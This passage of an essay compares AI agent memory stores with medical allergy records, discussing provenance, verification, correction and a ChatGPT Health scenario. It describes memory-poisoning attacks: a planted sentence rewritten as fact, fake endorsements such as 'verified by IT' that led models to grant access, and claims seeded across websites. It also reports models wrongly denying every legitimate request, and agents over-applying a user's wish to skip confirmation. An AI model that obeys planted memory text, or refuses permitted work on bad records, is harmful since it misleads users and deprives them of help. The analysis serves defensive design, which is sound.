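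A memory store can avoid the problem that visible copying solves. Clinicians copy text partly because the original may be buried among hundreds of notes. A memory store can keep one entry and let software find it each time. When copies do exist, tracing them seems better left to software than to the agent. Wang and colleagues, who designed Tether, report that showing the agent the links between entries was less safe and used more text than having software act on them.

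The case for a second source is strong, although the sources in the AI experiments were correct. Refusing every doubtful request isn't a safe substitute for checking, because a wrong memory can also make an agent too strict. When Kwon reversed the test, so that Alice was an admin but the memory listed her as a viewer, all three models tested denied every legitimate request. A wrong penicillin allergy label similarly keeps a useful drug from a patient.

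Asking the user again can reveal that an entry misstates the original claim, as when an "allergy" turns out to have been an upset stomach. An agent can do this easily, but the wording matters. If it asks "Your record lists a penicillin allergy, is that right?", the user may say yes because a doctor once read out the same record. "What happened when you took penicillin?" is more likely to produce new information. Asking is much less useful when the user only heard the claim from somebody else. For example, the user who mentioned Alice's promotion may have nothing to add.

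Hospitals' experience with deleting allergy labels supports correcting records without erasing them. *Reconciliation of health records following penicillin allergy testing of hospitalized patients* reports that 144 of 146 tested patients were not allergic. Staff wrote orders to update 145 of the charts, but 32 patients with negative tests still had the label. Molloy, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* that a deleted label may return if a patient reports the allergy again, a clinician finds it in an old note, or another hospital's system sends it back.

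Estimates of how often removed allergy labels return vary widely. Molloy and colleagues cite studies in which about 7% returned, while *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy “safety alert” with beta-lactam medication history* gives 36% to 49% within a year for hospital inpatients. The next person to read the allergy list can't tell from a missing entry that somebody has already investigated the claim. *Penicillin Allergy Assessment and Skin Testing in the Outpatient Setting* therefore recommends a placeholder with the date and result of the test. A memory store needs a placeholder too, since a deleted claim can also return there.

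A correction can also remove too much. If two independent sources support an entry and one turns out to be wrong, the entry may still be sound. He and Yu handle this by withdrawing support only when no complete, valid line of evidence remains.

Letting people review what is stored about them works best when they are the users. A user can open a list of memories and see that one is wrong. But someone who is described in a colleague's agent's memory will probably never see the entry, so the developer can't count on them to correct it.

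### Where the comparison breaks

A doctor who doubts an entry can usually examine the patient or order a test. An agent can check a claim only against the sources its developers have connected it to. Without a staff directory, it can't find out Alice's role, and asking the same user again will probably produce the same claim. It then has to refuse the request, pass it to a human or accept the risk that the claim is false. With a directory, the agent can check more easily than the doctor, because it can look Alice up before every important request, while a penicillin allergy test takes a clinic visit and carries a small risk.

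A signed medical note identifies someone whom colleagues can question and a court can hold responsible. There may be no such person to answer for the word "verified" in an agent's memory. Kwon tried four false endorsements, including "verified by IT" and "HR-confirmed", and each led all five models to grant access they should have refused.

The nearest equivalent to a signature is a log that the model can't write itself. Wang and colleagues come close to this in Tether, which instructs the model that writes the memory to record a pass only if the checking tool returned one. The model may downgrade an old result by reasoning, but it may not create a new pass that way. A developer could enforce the same rule in software, so that it wouldn't depend on the model following the instruction. The log still wouldn't settle who is responsible when the agent makes a harmful decision.

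Software has an advantage over hospital staff in filling in fields. Most hospital systems make details of an allergic reaction optional, according to Molloy and colleagues, and 30% to 50% of allergy labels lack the information needed to judge the risk. One hospital team added a standard section to its notes and had pharmacists check it. After a year, the share of complete labels had risen from 20% to 45%. In Kwon's small pilot for *Explicit, Not Longer*, a model asked to fill in the claim, source, certainty and date did so in all ten records.

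A field can be filled in and still be wrong, as the templated examinations in emergency notes show. If software requires a date, it must also accept "unknown", or the model may invent a date.

Software can also enforce a rule that a clinician would ignore. Molloy and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode more than 80% of allergy alerts. Some of those overrides may correct for bad records. Among the patients tested for penicillin allergy in hospital, 14 later returned, needed antibiotics and still had an allergy label. Doctors gave 12 of them a penicillin-type drug anyway. At most one of the 14 had tested positive, so a program that always followed the label would have denied nearly all of them a suitable drug. A strictly enforced rule therefore needs a quick way to challenge the record it relies on.

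The largest difference may be deliberate deception. Patients sometimes mislead doctors, but an agent routinely reads emails and web pages from strangers who may be trying to control what it does. In Kwon's tests, one planted sentence was enough, because mem0 rewrote it as a dated fact about Alice. Preserving the original wording protects against careless rewriting but not against an attacker who writes confidently.

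An attacker can also plant the same claim on several websites so that it seems to have independent support. He and Yu's test for shared sources can't detect this if the attacker hides the common origin. For consequential actions, requiring a source that outsiders can't edit, such as the company's own directory, is safer.

### Sorting statements by what could settle them

Some memory products already sort what users say. *QUMem* (2026) separates facts, preferences and "transferable insights". Its examples are that a user joined a swimming club, prefers swimming classes with a supportive environment, and tends to choose low-pressure places to exercise. The last is the model's conclusion, or assessment, and the user may disagree with it.

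This sorting helps a model find relevant memories, but it doesn't show how to check them. A membership list could confirm that the user belongs to a swimming club, but nobody else can confirm that the user felt dizzy in the pool. The following scheme, which nobody has tested as a whole, sorts statements by the evidence that could confirm or refute them.

| Kind of statement | What could settle it | What to store | What to do |
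|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: "Keep your answers short" | The user's word | The wording, the date and the task it concerned | Follow it for similar tasks, and ask before applying it to riskier ones |
| Private experience: "I felt dizzy this morning" | Only the user can report it directly | The user's words, when it happened and when they mentioned it | Accept it as a report, ask for details if they matter, and don't assume a cause |
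| Checkable fact: "I finished the antibiotic course last week" | A record, measurement or test, depending on the fact | The claim, its source, and the date and result of any check | Check it before any action that could do serious harm |
| Claim about someone else: "Alice got promoted" | The other person or an independent record | Who said it, whom it concerns and how the speaker knows | Don't treat it as permission, and check it before acting |

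Users can't easily be wrong about whether they want short answers now, though they can be wrong about facts in their own lives. The main risk with a preference is applying it too widely, as some agents did with a request to stop asking for confirmation during coding chores. A preference also doesn't give the user new authority, so someone who sincerely prefers to skip the manager's approval may still have no right to.

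Labeling private experiences "unverified" can do harm. The label would apply to every report of pain, and a later reader might take it as doubt. Labeling these experiences "reported by the user" is enough.

True reports can still give a false picture. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PIA*, describe a consumer health assistant's memory system. In a small pilot, eight of the nine nights with a sleep report were bad. People tend to mention sleep when it goes wrong, so averaging these reports would make their sleep look worse than it was. The system now records how many nights have reports and treats the others as missing.

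Many sentences need more than one memory entry. If a user writes, "My doctor says my asthma has gone, and I hate the inhaler anyway", the first half is a checkable claim that the user heard from someone else, and the second half is a preference. An agent that stored the sentence as "User doesn't want asthma treatment" would lose both the doctor's opinion and the chance to check it.

"I'm allergic to penicillin" can also combine different kinds of claims. Whether the user is allergic now can be checked. Any itching the user remembers was a private experience. If the user knows about a rash only from a parent, that part is the parent's account.

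### A penicillin allergy in a health assistant

Many people already give AI systems their medical information. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) cites surveys in which about a third of US adults had asked a language model health questions in the past year, and 41% of that group had uploaded personal medical information. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that US users could connect their medical records directly to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

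Suppose the patient with the sore throat connects her clinic's records to ChatGPT, including the entry "Penicillin: rash", and also tells it that she is allergic to penicillin. ChatGPT now has the claim from two places, but her mother is the original source of both.

OpenAI keeps the two kinds of information partly separate. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can create memories from conversations but not directly from imported records, and it can't change a clinic's records. However, a conversation about an imported record can create a memory. If the patient asks which antibiotics she can take, the clinic's entry could pass into ChatGPT's memory that way. If she later disconnects the clinic, OpenAI deletes the imported data within 30 days, but information already in her conversations remains until she deletes them. The memory might therefore outlast the imported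 entry it came from.

Users can review their conditions, medicines and family history, confirm what the records contain, and mark a condition or medicine as no longer current. Review by the person described could catch mistakes such as a husband's record that lists his wife's operation. But a user's confirmation doesn't verify the entry. Someone who confirms "asthma" may only be repeating what a doctor told them, and that doctor may have written the entry.

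The help page suggests using the product to find a restaurant that accommodates an allergy, but it does not list allergies among the details that users can review in this way or explain how to correct an imported allergy. OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date and tells users to check important details against the original source, which for this patient is a note of what she herself said.

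A more useful entry would label the allergy as reported but untested, identify who described the rash, and note that the clinic's entry came from the same source.

The system that Yoon and colleagues describe could store much of this. It keeps a quotation with each record and stores the date of the event separately from the date the user mentioned it. The model copies phrases such as "three days ago", and a program works out the date. If the user gives no date, the event date field stays empty.

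The assistant could next look for independent evidence. *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy “safety alert” with beta-lactam medication history* criticizes hospital systems for prominently displaying allergy alerts but not the evidence that a patient has since taken related drugs safely. If the imported records show a 2019 prescription for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, the assistant should ask the patient whether she took it, since the prescription doesn't prove that she did. If she says she finished the course without trouble, the assistant should suggest that she see a clinician about an allergy assessment, not tell her that penicillin is safe.

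Searching the records can also miss an allergy. When the store has no match for a drug the user asks about, Yoon and colleagues' system returns no result instead of the nearest match. That is sensible, since a similar-sounding drug could be the wrong one. But when this patient asks about amoxicillin, the software has to recognise it as a penicillin, or "no result" could look like "no allergy". He and Yu's rule that a missing record never shows that a claim is false helps guard against this mistake.

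Pugh and colleagues take a different view of how much an entry's age should matter. They instruct their model to trust old medicine lists less, but to give allergies "high authority regardless of their age". It makes sense to keep warning about an old allergy, because missing a real one could kill the patient. But the assistant can do so without assuming that the patient is still allergic, since penicillin allergies often fade. An old, untested entry should lead to caution and an offer of testing. The Verily experiment included only six discrepancies involving allergies, too few to settle the question. The model found all six when it had accurate memories and four when it had to rely on the system's own memories.

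Suppose an allergy clinic then tests the patient and finds no allergy, and she tells the assistant. Her statement is a reported claim about a finding, and the imported record still contradicts it. If the assistant always used the newest statement, as Zhu and Wu say the memory product Hindsight does, it would drop the warning based only on her report. She may be right, but she may also have misunderstood which drug the clinic tested. She might never get the allergy label removed, however, if the assistant always used the imported record.

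The assistant should keep both entries and look for the clinic's report. If the report confirms the negative test, the assistant can mark the allergy as refuted in its own memory, with the date and result. It should also suggest that she ask her other doctors to update their records, since it can't do that for her and her next doctor may well work from a different record. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* (Xanthos, 2026) treats correcting a record and changing a patient's later care as separate outcomes.

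The old label may also return when the assistant next imports data from another hospital. If the assistant has kept the test result and its date, it can recognise the label as the claim the clinic already tested. But if the import describes a reaction that happened after the test, that is new evidence, and the assistant should restore the warning and tell her to speak to a clinician.
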